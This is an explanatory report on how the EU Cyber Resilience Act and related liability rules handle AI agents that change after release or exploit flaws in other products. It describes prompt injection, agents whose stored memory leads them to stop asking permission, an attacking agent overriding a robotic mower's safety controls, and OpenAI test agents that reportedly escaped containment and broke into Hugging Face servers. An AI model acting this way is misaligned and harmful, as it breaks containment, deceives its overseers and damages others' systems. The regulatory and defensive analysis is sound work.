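# Cybersecurity certification, vulnerability duties and product liability for AI agents that change or exploit flaws after release

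## What product rules assume about software, and what agents change

Product security law sets the conditions for selling connected hardware and software, and the compensation companies owe when those products harm someone. It grew out of rules for physical goods such as toys and machinery. A maker finishes the product, checks it or pays an outside body to check it, sells it, and repairs faults found later. Software has never quite fitted this pattern, because makers keep updating it after sale. AI agents, which pursue a goal by planning steps and operating other software, fit it worse. An agent can behave differently in its sixth month of use than on its first day, even if nobody has released a new version. Some agents can also find security flaws in other products and break in through them.

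The most directly relevant law is the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (CRA, 2024). It covers nearly all connected hardware and software sold in the EU, though medical devices and cars have their own rules. It has required makers to report certain flaws since 11 September 2026, and most of their other duties begin on 11 December 2027.

### Flaws, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a flaw in a product that an attacker can use. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) gives an example from robotics: every Unitree G1 humanoid robot carried the same built-in encryption keys, which let an attacker send the robot commands over Bluetooth and take full control of it. An exploit is a working method, often a short program, for breaking in through such a flaw. A patch is the maker's correction, which protects users only once they install it. A zero-day is a flaw that has no patch because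 the maker does not yet know about it. Once somebody discloses a flaw publicly, attackers race to write exploits before users install patches. Security researchers measure the attackers' speed by the time to exploit, which is the interval between disclosure and the first known attack.

The EU's CRA distinguishes three grades of flaw and sets different duties depending on the grade. A plain vulnerability is any weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. An exploitable vulnerability is one that an adversary could use effectively under practical conditions, so a bug in code that no outsider can reach might not qualify. An actively exploited vulnerability is one that reliable evidence shows a malicious actor has used without the system owner's permission.

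### How a product reaches the EU market

EU product laws share a template that dates from 2008, the New Legislative Framework. *European product act* (Ashton, 2026) describes its history. Legislators write only the essential requirements, which are broad aims such as an appropriate level of cybersecurity, and European standards bodies work out the technical detail in harmonised standards. If a maker follows an officially listed standard, authorities start by assuming that the product complies, which is called a presumption of conformity. Makers may choose another technical solution, but they must then explain in more detail how the product meets the law, according to the European Union's *Conformity assessment* guidance. Standards for the CRA are only beginning to appear, and the European Commission announced the first in *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience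 Act*.

The next step is the conformity assessment, which checks that the product meets the essential requirements. The maker does this alone for many products, but for riskier ones the law requires a notified body, an independent organisation that a national government has authorised for the task. The maker compiles the technical documentation, signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. The mark is the maker's own statement, and no central EU office grants it.

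The maker can then place the product on the market, which in EU law means supplying it there for the first time. From that point national market surveillance authorities may inspect it, demand the documentation and impose fines. In 2024 they checked only 102 products per million inhabitants, counting goods of every kind, and Ashton reports that the Commission called this level of surveillance insufficient. For most products, then, the maker's declaration is probably the only assurance a buyer gets.

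The declaration is also tied to a date. The European Union's *CE marking* guidance states that the mark refers to compliance when the product entered the market, and that it may no longer hold if somebody else modifies the product after sale. Under this point-in-time conformity, the date applies to each unit, so a router sold in March should already contain every relevant security patch available by March. The CRA adds a support period, during which the maker must keep handling vulnerabilities and supplying security updates, but the assessment happens only once unless the maker changes the product substantially.

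Before agents were an issue, the Commission's 2022 evaluation of the framework found that its focus on the first sale works badly for goods that people repair or recycle, because their compliance might need checking again later. The Commission planned to propose a revision, the European Product Act, in the second half of 2026. The evaluation's concern was the reuse of goods, though. Learning software is a harder case because its changes, unlike repairs, may not happen on a particular day or be carried out by anyone.

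For security the one-time check leans on further assumptions. Mayoral-Vilches counts four, none of them written in the CRA:

- finding flaws takes scarce human skill;
- a maker can list a product's known exploitable flaws on the day of sale;
- attacks are distinct enough to notice one by one;
- repairs keep up with discoveries.

This is one engineer's reconstruction, not the legislators' stated reasoning. The drafters could plausibly have thought this way, though, since the Commission published its proposal in September 2022, about ten weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. All four assumptions concern attackers and defenders. Agents that change in use also call into question a simpler assumption, that the product a customer uses is still the one that was assessed.

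Product rules of this kind are one of several legal tools for dealing with unsafe software, and the tools differ in when they apply and who has to act. In regulation, a legislature sets requirements that makers must meet before they sell, and public authorities enforce them. In certification, an independent body examines a product against a published standard and issues a certificate. Makers usually seek certificates to show to customers, although the Commission can make them compulsory for some critical products. Negligence applies only after harm, when the injured person sues and has to prove that the maker failed to take reasonable care. Strict liability also begins with an injured person's claim, but the claimant only has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (PLD) extends strict liability to software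 and applies to products sold after 9 December 2026. According to the CRA's preamble, a maker who fails to supply security updates could be liable in this way.

### What an adaptive agent is

An adaptive agent is an AI system that plans and acts through software tools and whose behaviour can change after release. The EU's AI Act, its general law on AI systems, does not define agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a compliance guide for companies that supply agents, identifies them by five traits. An agent breaks a goal into smaller tasks and puts them in order. It uses outside tools such as databases, browsers and code interpreters. It carries out intermediate steps without asking a person to approve each one. It changes things outside itself, for instance by sending an email or writing a file. Finally, it checks the results and adjusts its plan. A coding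 agent fixing a bug, for example, will read the program, write a change, run the tests and try something else if one fails. Some adaptation is therefore part of the design, and customers expect it.

Most agents today run on a large language model, a program that produces text by applying many numbers, called weights, to its input text. The weights stay the same between training runs, but the agent's behaviour can still change in at least five ways.

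- Context within a session. The model responds to everything it receives, including files and web pages that the agent opens along the way. If a stranger has left a note in the code telling AI tools to skip the tests, the agent may skip them. Security engineers call this kind of planted instruction prompt injection. The effect normally ends with the session.
- Stored memory. Many agents save notes for later use. A user who waves through several unreviewed changes may find that the agent has recorded this as a preference and stopped asking. Nannini and colleagues report that the Spanish data protection authority regards lasting memory as a high-risk feature and wants strict limits on how long agents keep it.
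- New tools. A customer who connects the agent to the company's payment system has given it new powers, though its code is the same as before.
- A swapped underlying model. Many suppliers of agents rent the model from another company. When that company replaces the model with a newer one, every agent that runs on it may act differently, and the agent's supplier may not have chosen the change.
- Further training. The maker adjusts the weights, perhaps using feedback from customers, and sends out the result.

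Further training resembles an ordinary software update because someone decides to do it, and it has a date and usually a version number. A model swap also has a date, but a company the customer has never dealt with may make the decision. Context, memory and new tools do not appear in the maker's release history, and the gradual change they cause is called behavioural drift.

The AI Act's definition of an AI system includes "adaptiveness after deployment", which Nannini and colleagues read as covering memory, learning from context and adjustment to feedback. But they found that, as of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance on agents or on behaviour that changes during use. It is also unsettled when drift in behaviour amounts to a substantial modification, meaning a change after sale that makes the law treat the product as new.

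### Three situations

An agent can have different roles in a security case, and arguments about "AI and the CRA" often go wrong by mixing them up. The agent may be the product that the rules cover, it may be a tool that someone uses on another maker's product, or it may break into a system that nobody told it to access.

A coding agent sold as an extension for a code editor is an example of the agent as product. Nannini and colleagues classify such an extension as a product with digital elements, the CRA's term for the hardware and software it covers, because the company places it on the market and it connects to a network. The category includes remote data processing that the maker is responsible for and that the product needs to work, so the servers behind the extension can count as part of the product. An agent that customers reach only through a website may fall outside the CRA, and EU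 rules on the security of cloud providers may apply instead.

An agent that attacks another product raises separate problems. Mayoral-Vilches describes a case in which an agent chained together 38 AI-discovered vulnerabilities in a Hookii robotic lawn mower, overriding its safety controls and its geofence, the virtual boundary that keeps it in the garden. The same weaknesses exposed a fleet of at least 267 mowers. The regulated product here is the mower, and the problem does not depend on any AI inside it. Even if the maker left the software unchanged for a year, the owner would be less safe if such attacking agents became cheap during that time. Mayoral-Vilches, whose company Alias Robotics develops security agents for both attack and defence, limits the argument in *Certifying Ghosts* to this situation and leaves the security of agents as products to others. Criminals and paid testers can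 use the same agent in the same way, but the testers have the owner's permission.

Sometimes no person chooses the target. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a security test got out of their closed environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Such an agent may never have been on sale. Most EU product duties begin when a company first supplies a product commercially, so they probably do not yet apply to an agent that only its developer runs. The CRA allows a maker to give others unfinished software for testing, for a limited period and with a visible notice that the software does not comply. The maker should assess the risks beforehand. This provision does not cover a company testing its own agent on its own machines, because the company is not supplying the software to anyone.

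One agent can move between these roles. The coding agent from the editor extension may probe another firm's software on a customer's instructions, and at another time go beyond those instructions.

### Four views and five questions

Most views on what to do fall into four positions. Some hold that the CRA can absorb agents, because it asks makers to keep assessing risks and handling flaws throughout the support period and does not demand a flawless product. Others, including Mayoral-Vilches, think a one-time assessment no longer means much and want continuous conformity, with repeated checks while the product is in use. A third group would rely mainly on compensation law, since a company that must pay for the harm its agent does has a reason to prevent it, however much the agent has changed. A fourth group puts more trust in voluntary commitments and the purchasing power of large customers,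 and looks to the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which promotes "secure by design", the principle that makers rather than users should carry the burden of security.

Five questions divide them.

1. When has an agent changed so much since its sale that the law should regard it as a new product, which somebody must assess again?
2. What can a security certificate truthfully attest about a system that may not behave next month as it did under test?
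3. Can duties to report and repair vulnerabilities keep pace once machines do the searching?
4. Who answers when an agent breaks into someone else's system, especially if nobody has yet sold it?
5. Do the EU's new liability rules reach harm from software that went on learning after its maker let it go?

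## The view that the Cyber Resilience Act can absorb agents

People who think the CRA can handle agents stress that it regulates a company's security process and does not demand a flawless product. They see an agent that changes after sale as a harder case of a familiar problem, since ordinary software also changes and becomes less safe as attackers find new methods. Hardly anyone seems to have argued this at length for agents in particular, so the case rests mostly on the Act's wording and on how the Commission has applied it.

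The Commission gave one clear sign that it agrees in late 2025, when it described the product categories that need stricter assessment. Its entry on web browsers, as reproduced by Springlex (2025), includes "browsers with AI agent integration". The legislators also had attacks on AI in mind. Under recital 51 of the Cyber Resilience Act, makers of products that are also high-risk systems under the AI Act should consider data poisoning, which means corrupting the data a model learns from, and adversarial attacks, which use inputs built to mislead it.

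According to recital 1, the European Union adopted the CRA because products were full of vulnerabilities that makers patched inconsistently, and because buyers could not tell which products were secure. EU governments called for rules on connected devices in December 2020, and the European Parliament did so in June 2021. The Act entered into force on 10 December 2024, but most of its duties start only in December 2027. No authority has yet enforced those duties against an agent or anything else, so both sides base their arguments on the Act's text.

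The most detailed reading of the Cyber Resilience Act is the guidance the Commission approved on 27 July 2026. It has 84 pages and 67 examples, use cases and flowcharts, according to *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), a summary by the security consultancy SCHUTZWERK. The guidance is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the law firm Jones Day expects authorities and notified bodies to consult it (*EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). *European Commission guidance on the CRA*, from cyberresilienceact.eu, lists the guidance's worked cases on remote processing as a banking app, a smart thermostat, an e-reader, an industrial robot and a cellular network, none of which is an AI agent. The Commission may cover the overlap with the AI Act in later guidance, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

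### Which agents count as products

A company might sell a coding agent as a command-line tool, a program that developers install on their own computers and control by typing instructions. The language model that selects the agent's next action usually runs on a remote server.

A coding agent that users run on their own machines is clearly a product with digital elements, as an extension for a code editor is. The site cyberresilienceact.eu presents running on the user's machine as the deciding fact. A free agent can still be covered. Open-source software that earns its publisher nothing mostly falls outside the Act, but Orrick reports that free software counts as commercially supplied if the publisher uses it to make money from another product or service. An open-source coding agent that steers developers towards the publisher's paid model would probably meet that test.

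Under the guidance, remote processing on a server is part of the product if it happens at a distance, if the product could not perform one of its functions without it, and if the maker developed the software or took responsibility for its development. When the company runs its own model, all three conditions seem to hold, and the server falls under the same duties as the tool. Many companies rent a model instead. This looks similar to the closest example in SCHUTZWERK, a generic storage service from another supplier, which normally stays outside the product because the maker did not develop it. The company would have to take care when choosing and integrating the rented model (Article 13(5)), but the supplier, which offers a service over the internet, probably has no CRA duties of its own. The model, which does most to determine the agent's behaviour, can therefore fall outside the regulated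 product.

Under the guidance, every copy of a downloadable software version counts as placed on the market on the day the company first supplies that version, even if a customer downloads it a year later. An updated version keeps the old date unless the update is a substantial modification. In an example from the March 2026 draft, the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), a company first offers version 1.0.0 on 1 January 2028 and issues a slightly changed version 1.0.1 two weeks later. Both versions count as placed on the market on 1 January. The rule makes the Act workable for coding agents, which may get a new release every week, because a company could hardly assess each release from scratch. But it also means that an agent can run for a long time on its original assessment while many small releases alter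 it.

The Act's reporting duties already apply to agents on sale, but its other duties apply to a product sold before 11 December 2027 only if somebody substantially modifies it after that date. Even then, only the modified part has to comply, according to the Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group that had raised the issue with the Commission. A coding agent first released in 2026 could therefore stay outside most of the Act well beyond 2027.

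### What the maker of a coding agent would have to do

Under Article 13, compliance starts with a cybersecurity risk assessment. Before selling the tool, the company has to analyse the risks from the tool's intended purpose, its reasonably foreseeable use and the conditions in which it will run, including the assets it should protect and how long customers will use it. For a coding agent, a serious assessment would consider that developers open strangers' projects, that some of these contain planted instructions, and that tired users approve commands without reading them. It would also cover stored memory and the outside tools that customers connect, at least if the company advertises these features.

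The company must document its cybersecurity risk assessment and update it "as appropriate" throughout the support period (Article 13(3)). It must also record the vulnerabilities it learns about and relevant information from others (Article 13(7)). These duties are a good answer to the objection that the Act requires only one assessment of a product. If customers reported that agents with long memories stop asking for permission, the company would have to revisit its assessment, even if it had not released a new version.

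The guidance is fairly strict about how much risk may remain. According to Orrick, a product must have an appropriate level of cybersecurity, whatever the company's risk tolerance, commercial strategy or costs. If the available measures cannot reduce the risk enough, the company may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose. In a fictional example from SCHUTZWERK, the manual for a monitoring product tells customers to use it only in trusted networks, but this instruction cannot replace a login on the control interface. By the same reasoning, a warning to open only trusted projects probably would not excuse a coding agent that runs any command it finds in a file. The company could make a protected environment part of the tool's intended purpose, but that environment has to exist in practice and appear in the documentation.

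Part I of Annex I lists the properties a product must have, and the risk assessment determines which of them are relevant. The drafters did not write the list for agents, and no authority has confirmed how it applies to them, but plausible readings for the coding agent are easy to find.

| Requirement in Annex I, Part I, point 2 | Possible meaning for the coding agent |
|---|---|
| (b) Secure default settings and a way back to the original state | The agent asks before it runs commands, and one command wipes its stored memory |
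| (d) Protection from unauthorised access | The agent can open the project folder but not the developer's saved passwords |
| (f) Protection of data, commands and settings from changes the user did not authorise | Text in a file or web page cannot change the agent's instructions, and the user gets a warning if it does |
| (g) Use of necessary data only | The tool sends the model the relevant files and leaves the rest of the disk alone |
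| (k) Measures that reduce the impact of an incident | Commands run in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what they can touch |
| (l) A record of relevant internal activity, which users can switch off | The tool logs every command, file change and new connection |

Most of these measures belong in ordinary code around the model. Nannini and colleagues list "privilege minimization outside the generative model" among the compliance problems specific to agents. This means giving the agent only the powers its task needs and enforcing those limits with conventional software, so that security does not depend on the model following an instruction. This approach is probably the best argument for the view that the CRA can absorb agents. If the sandbox blocks all network traffic, an agent whose memory has drifted harmfully still cannot send the project's files to anyone. The company can test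 the sandbox like any other software, even if the model's behaviour remains partly unpredictable.

The argument weakens as the agent is allowed to do more. Developers want a coding agent to install packages, look up documentation and upload finished code. Each of these permissions opens a route that the sandbox no longer blocks, and security along that route depends on the model again.

Point 2(a), which requires that the product reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities, is harder to satisfy. The Act's definition of a vulnerability includes a "susceptibility" of the product, and a language model's tendency to follow planted instructions looks like one. Developers know about it, attackers can exploit it in practice, and no known technique reliably removes it. Read literally, the rule might forbid the sale of nearly every coding agent.

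Defenders of the Act can reply that the requirements in point 2 apply "where applicable" and on the basis of the risk assessment, and that the Commission accepts that makers cannot eliminate risk. They can also separate the general weakness from a specific attack. If a researcher shows that a particular line in a project file makes version 2.1 upload the user's passwords, the company knows of an exploitable vulnerability and should stop supplying version 2.1. The general weakness would be a risk that the company has to manage. This distinction seems workable, but the Act does not draw it, and a market surveillance authority could reasonably interpret the Act more strictly.

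### Repairs, components and support

Part II of Annex I sets requirements for handling vulnerabilities throughout the support period. The company must test the product regularly, repair vulnerabilities without delay, publish details of those it has fixed, and distribute security updates free of charge. It also needs a policy for receiving reports from outside researchers. Separate deadlines apply to reporting exploited flaws to the authorities.

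The testing duty does the most to address changing behaviour. According to Orrick, the maker must regularly review whether new threats or vulnerabilities call for different tests, not just repeat the same ones, and the frequency should match the risk. A company could comply by attacking its own agent every week with the latest injection techniques, including copies with months of accumulated memory. But the Act does not clearly require it to examine the agents its customers are running. Those agents' stored notes and connected tools may exist only on the customers' machines, and customers can switch off the activity log. The agents the company tests may therefore differ in important ways from the agents in use.

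Part II also requires a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the product's components that covers at least those it uses directly (its top-level dependencies). This works for ordinary program libraries. When somebody finds a flaw in a library, the company can check whether its tool contains that library, and it must report flaws that it finds itself to the library's maintainer (Article 13(6)). A rented model on another company's server fits less well. It is not obviously a component "contained in" the tool, so a list could omit it and still satisfy the law. The Commission could correct this without new legislation, since Article 13(24) lets it specify the format and elements of the list. Even then, customers might not see the entry, because the company can decide whether to share the list.

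Where technically feasible, the company must also provide security updates separately from new functions, so that users do not have to install new features just to stay secure (Recital 57). This is easy for a repair to the sandbox. But if the company retrains the model to resist an attack, the retraining may also affect how the agent writes code, and nobody may be able to separate the two effects. The words "where technically feasible" would probably excuse the company, but customers would still receive changed behaviour along with the security fix.

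The support period must be at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time (Article 13(8)). The company must tell buyers the month and year the period ends. Five years is a long time to support an agent, because model suppliers regularly retire old models. But when setting the period, the company may take into account how long other suppliers support the components that provide core functions, which would presumably include a rented model. It may also stop repairing older versions if customers can move to the latest one free of charge and without extra costs for their hardware or software. SCHUTZWERK reports that new hardware would count as such a cost, but ordinary testing and configuration would not. Minor updates do not automatically start a new five-year period, according to the Cybersecurity Coalition.

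In practice these rules push customers towards the newest version. This is normally good for security, but a bank that has spent months checking how an agent behaves may have to choose between an unfamiliar new version and an old one that no longer receives security fixes. The cost of checking the new version may well count as ordinary testing.

Article 13(21) is the strongest clause for this view. From the first sale until support ends, a company that knows or has reason to believe that its product does not meet the essential requirements must immediately correct it, or withdraw or recall it. Article 64 sets fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching the main duties. These provisions make it hard to argue that the maker's responsibility for the product's properties ends on the day of sale. But the duty depends on what the company knows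 or has reason to believe, and the company may never learn of a gradual change in one customer's agent.

### Agents that customers use through a browser

Many people use agents through a website, without installing anything, while the agent runs on the provider's servers. The March draft mentioned remote access alongside downloads as a way of supplying software. The final guidance, as Orrick describes it, generally excludes software that runs remotely, because the provider has to supply the software to users so that they can operate it on their side. A customer who gives an agent a task through a command-line tool could therefore be using a regulated product, while a customer who gives the same agent the same task through a browser would not. The provider's server might also count as part of a product only when it handles requests from the tool.

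The usual reply is that another law, Directive (EU) 2022/2555 (NIS2), covers web services, as Recital 12 notes. NIS2 requires organisations in important sectors to manage their cybersecurity risks, and it applies to cloud services, including software that customers use online. But it regulates how an organisation protects itself. It has no equivalent of the list of product properties in Annex I, and it sets no support period. It also generally exempts companies below medium size, so a small start-up could offer a web agent to thousands of businesses and fall under neither law.

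The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, complains of the opposite problem: the guidance leaves cloud services that support a product exposed to duplicate duties under the CRA and NIS2. Both complaints can be right, because a large company with a downloadable agent and its own model servers may have to comply with two laws, while a small competitor that offers only a website has to comply with neither.

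It is unclear whether companies will move agents to the web to avoid the CRA. The regulation seems unlikely to determine where coding agents run, because many developers want the agent to work directly on their own machines. An agent that answers email or books travel usually needs nothing on the user's device, so its provider would give up little by moving it to the web.

### Harm without an attacker

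An agent can do damage even if it has no vulnerability and nobody has attacked it. For example, a customer service agent might refund the wrong people, or a sales agent might send thousands of misleading emails because its goal was badly worded.

The Act may cover some harms that involve no attacker. It defines cybersecurity risk as the potential for loss or disruption caused by an incident, and a company that reports a severe incident must state whether it suspects unlawful or malicious acts, which implies that some incidents involve no attacker. Annex I also requires protection against changes to data and programs that the user did not authorise. If a coding agent misreads an instruction and deletes a customer's database, an authority could plausibly treat the lack of safeguards as a breach. Few other harms fit this reading. Point 2(i), which deals with the product's effects on other people's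 systems, covers only the availability of their services. It would apply to an agent that overloads a website with requests, but not to one that copies private data from it.

The legislators deliberately limited the Act. Recital 50 describes it as a targeted law on cybersecurity and leaves other safety risks to other EU product rules or, where there are none, to the General Product Safety Regulation. Defenders of the Act can therefore say that the legislators never meant it to govern an agent's conduct in general, and that this doesn't show it fails at security. That reply is fair, but it depends on the other laws covering the remaining risks.

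For many AI agents, neither the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) nor the other EU laws considered here make a company show, before it sells the agent, that the agent behaves acceptably when nobody is attacking it. The General Product Safety Regulation protects the health and safety of consumers, so it is little help to a business whose agent pays the wrong supplier. The AI Act has detailed requirements for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, and a high-risk product that meets the CRA's requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements (Article 12 of the CRA). But agents in ordinary commercial use are mostly not high-risk. Nannini and colleagues sorted agents into nine categories and listed the laws that each one triggers. For a customer service agent that can issue refunds, they list the AI Act's transparency duty, data protection law and, on some platforms,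 the Digital Services Act. The agent becomes high-risk only if it plays a part in credit or insurance decisions. For coding agents, they list the transparency duty and, in some cases, the CRA.

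## The view that one-time conformity no longer means much

People who hold this view think the Cyber Resilience Act's (CRA) check before sale loses most of its meaning once cheap AI agents can search any product for flaws. They accept that the Act also gives makers many duties after the sale. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches made the fullest case for this view in *Certifying Ghosts* (July 2026), though he supports the Act's aims and considers it well designed for the world its drafters knew. The article seems to have drawn no detailed published reply, so objections to it must come mostly from the Act's text and the Commission's explanations of it.

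### Four premises about the world outside the product

Mayoral-Vilches thinks legislators reasonably assumed that security would follow if makers assessed risks, handled flaws and supplied updates. In his view, that assumption is correct only if his four premises hold in the world outside the product.

He thinks the least damaged premise is that finding flaws takes scarce human skill. When an outside researcher needed weeks to find a flaw, a small security team could handle the reports it received. Agents can produce far more candidate flaws than such a team can examine, so the team spends its time deciding which ones matter. Makers can still do this work, though it is a burden.

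He also thinks the Act assumes that a maker can know a product's exploitable flaws on the day of sale. The Act bans only known exploitable vulnerabilities, which is reasonable while unknown flaws are hard to find, because attackers can't use a flaw that nobody has found. If anyone can send an agent to find one on demand, a product with no known flaws may be easy to break into the week it is sold.

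The duty to report actively exploited flaws also depends on attacks being rare enough to notice. If agents constantly probe every connected device, makers may report almost everything or miss the attacks that matter.

Finally, repairs have to keep pace with discoveries. Mayoral-Vilches cites data in which attackers were using at least half of 2025's exploited flaws by the day each was disclosed, though he concedes that most of the speed-up in exploitation happened before capable agents existed.

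### Provisions that bend and provisions that break

Mayoral-Vilches sorts the Act's provisions by how agents affect them. A provision bends if agents make it more expensive to follow but it still works, and better guidance can repair it. It breaks if agents remove a premise it depends on. A maker can then follow the provision perfectly and still issue a declaration that gives buyers no reliable information about the product's security.

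He reasons that an assessment measures a product against the attackers of its day, so a certificate stays valid only while the surroundings stay similar, much as a flood survey of a house is useful only while the river behaves as it did before. He uses "certificate" loosely, to include the maker's own declaration and the CE mark.

| Provision of the CRA | What attacking agents change | His verdict |
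|---|---|---|
| Handling flaws according to risk | Makers face many more candidate flaws and have to sort them | Bends |
| Reports within 24 hours, 72 hours and 14 days | Attacks come faster, but makers can still report them | Bends |
| Coordinated disclosure of flaws that outsiders find | One technique may work on a whole family of devices, while disclosure deals with one product at a time | Bends, and may break |
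| Support period | Attackers improve faster than a period tied to the product's lifetime allows for | Bends, and may break |
| Reporting only actively exploited flaws | Constant automated attacks make the trigger uninformative | Breaks |
| No known exploitable flaws at sale | Agents find on demand what nobody knew at sale | Breaks |
| Repair without delay | Attackers strike before users have installed the update | Breaks |
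| One-time conformity assessment | The result describes the threats of one particular day | Breaks |
| New assessment after a substantial modification | The events that matter happen outside the product | Breaks |

The provisions he considers broken include those that make the CE mark meaningful to a buyer. The provisions he thinks still function mostly govern how the maker organises its work.

Some of Mayoral-Vilches's verdicts are less convincing than others. A maker who issues a fix in two days meets the duty to repair without delay even if some attackers were quicker, and the fix still protects everyone those attackers had not yet reached. The duty therefore seems to bend rather than break. The verdict on risk-based handling, by contrast, may be too mild. Such handling assumes that makers can predict which flaws attackers will use, but Mayoral-Vilches reports in an appendix that the two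 scoring systems the industry relies on predict this badly. He acknowledges the connection but leaves the verdict unchanged.

### The unchanged camera

Mayoral-Vilches concludes that the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) "has no variable for the adversary". His central example is an ordinary internet-connected camera that passes its assessment and whose maker never alters its software. A year later, somebody releases an attacking agent that reliably breaks into cameras of this type. Every unit has become exploitable, although neither the maker nor the owners did anything. The CRA defines a substantial modification as a change to the product (Article 3(30)), so no rule triggers a new conformity assessment. The AI Act does not help either, because the camera contains no AI.

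He is right that nothing would trigger a new conformity assessment. The broader conclusion goes too far, because the maker's risk assessment does take attackers into account, and the maker must keep it up to date during the support period. The European Commission's *FAQs on the CRA* state that a maker may consider reasonable projections of how threats will change over the product's lifetime. They also advise makers to choose a threat model that suits the product, one that includes state-backed hackers for critical infrastructure and a less demanding one for consumer goods. But makers can decide whether to consider such projections, and cheap AI agents undermine the assumption that a household camera faces only weak attackers.

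Authorities also have a power that none of his nine verdicts covers. Under Article 54 of the European Union's Act, a market surveillance authority must evaluate a product if it has sufficient reason to think that the product presents a significant cybersecurity risk. Under Article 57, the authority must require measures, which can include a recall, if the product also endangers people's health, the services of essential organisations or another public interest. This applies even if the product and the maker's processes comply fully. The Commission can ask authorities to investigate and, in urgent cases, can itself order a recall across the EU. These articles don't require the danger to come from a change in the product, so Article 57 seems to cover a compliant camera that becomes dangerous because attackers have improved.

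In practice this power may not help much. An authority must first learn that the camera has become dangerous, and European authorities inspect few products. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, can propose coordinated inspections of a product category based on makers' reports (Article 60), but those reports mostly arrive after attacks have begun. Mayoral-Vilches wants the rules to prompt action before then.

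He also says that the certificate becomes false, but this does not seem to fit what the maker declares. According to Sorena's compliance guide *Known exploitable vulnerabilities at launch*, the Commission applies the ban on known exploitable flaws when a product is placed on the market, and separate duties to handle vulnerabilities follow. So the camera maker's declaration is still true a year later, as a statement about the day of sale. If the camera is still in production, the maker also cannot keep selling new units with the flaw after learning of it.

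It would be fairer to call the mark out of date than false, but an out-of-date mark is still a problem for buyers. Under Recital 54, the legislators' aim is for products to be secure when they are sold and for as long as people are expected to use them. Somebody who sees a CE mark on a camera probably cares more about its security over years of use than on the first day. Mayoral-Vilches fears that a mark people trust for the wrong reason does more harm than no mark, because it moves risk to the buyers least able to see it. He gives no evidence about how buyers interpret the mark.

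### Continuous conformity

For the provisions that can adapt, he asks only for better guidance. Makers would show that they comply by giving evidence of how they set priorities, including whether attackers can reach a flaw and why the maker accepted any remaining risk, rather than by counting patches. Officials would check whether the 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines still make sense and whether makers should automate part of their reporting. They would also accept automated defence as a way to meet the duties on handling vulnerabilities.

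The provisions he considers broken need new law, and he proposes three changes:

- Conformity would become continuous, either through monitoring or through repeated assessments. A certificate would attest that a product is under constant defence, in which an agent keeps attacking it with current methods, works out which flaws are exploitable now and passes them on for repair.
- Officials would publish a baseline of what attackers can do and update it periodically. Makers would have to meet the ban on known exploitable flaws against that baseline, and not only against what they happened to know.
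- Important events outside the product would reopen the assessment, and the length of support would depend on how attackers' abilities develop instead of on a fixed number of years.

For the camera, the baseline in the first year might describe an attacker with a freely available agent and a few hundred euros to spend. When a much better agent appears, officials raise the baseline, the maker tests the camera again, and the camera fails. The maker must then repair it or give up the certificate. The proposal leaves open who writes the baseline, how quickly they can revise it, and what happens to cameras in people's homes between the failed test and the repair. If each revision took officials a year, as it easily might, the certificate would still lag behind the attackers.

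Part of this may be possible under the present law. Makers of goods in series production must take account of changes in the harmonised standards they use (Article 13(14)). If a standard for cameras described the attacker to test against, and the standards bodies later described a stronger one, the maker would have to take that change into account for cameras still in production. Cameras already sold would not benefit.

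Mayoral-Vilches acknowledges three difficulties. Today's defensive agents still need human supervision. A duty of continuous defence would cost makers money, although he thinks small makers could run a modest model on their own equipment. A defensive agent is also one more thing to attack, which is a serious problem because the agent would need deep access to the product and might itself behave differently over time. His remedy for outdated certificates therefore depends on reliably certifying that an adaptive agent is safe, which he leaves to other researchers.

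A subscription can also end because the company behind it goes out of business. In that case, Article 13(23) requires the company only to tell the authorities and, as far as possible, the users before it closes.

### Can defenders keep up?

Continuous conformity makes sense only if defenders can match attackers. Mayoral-Vilches relies partly on an earlier experiment he ran with colleagues, which pitted AI agents against each other in 23 attack-and-defence contests. The defending agents patched 54.3% of the vulnerabilities, while the attacking agents gained initial access in 28.3% of cases, a statistically significant difference. When the researchers counted a defence as successful only if it kept the service running and stopped every intrusion, the difference was no longer significant. He takes this as a sign that the two sides are evenly matched, but a test on only 23 contests can easily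 miss a real advantage for one side.

The more direct evidence comes from tests on two robots, the Unitree G1 humanoid and the Hookii lawn mower. An attacking agent tried to take over each robot, first without protection and then with the Robot Immune System, a commercial security product that includes a defensive agent. The protection cut the attacker's success from 79% of its objectives to 14% on the humanoid, and from 75% to 8% on the mower. The attacker never gained control of safety-critical functions on the protected robots. The system detected the intrusion in under 8 seconds on the humanoid, which kept working, and in under 12 seconds on the mower, which came to a safe stop.

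Mayoral-Vilches's company, Alias Robotics, sells this product and ran the trials, and he ends his article by urging makers to install defensive agents before any law requires it. His commercial interest in being right is a reason to want someone else to repeat the trials, though it does not weaken his reading of the Act, which anyone can check. He gives the percentages without the number of runs and describes the response timings as illustrative.

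The design of the trials matters more than who ran them. The Robot Immune System combines the defensive agent with conventional measures such as a firewall and tighter settings. The trials compared this whole package with no protection, so the firewall may have provided most of the benefit. If so, the results support ordinary good security more than continuous defence by agents.

The robots are also poor examples of products that were secure when sold and became exploitable later. Mayoral-Vilches calls the undefended robots "fully conformant", but most of the Act's duties do not apply until December 2027, and every humanoid shipped with the same built-in keys, which an honest assessment under Annex I would probably have rejected. The trials therefore show that active protection greatly helps a badly secured robot, but not that a compliant product can become insecure without being changed,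 and he offers no documented case of that. His evidence for continuous checking also comes from a test at one point in time. To show that the defence keeps up, the trials would have to be repeated for a year or two against each new generation of attacking agents.

### Others who doubt the one-time check

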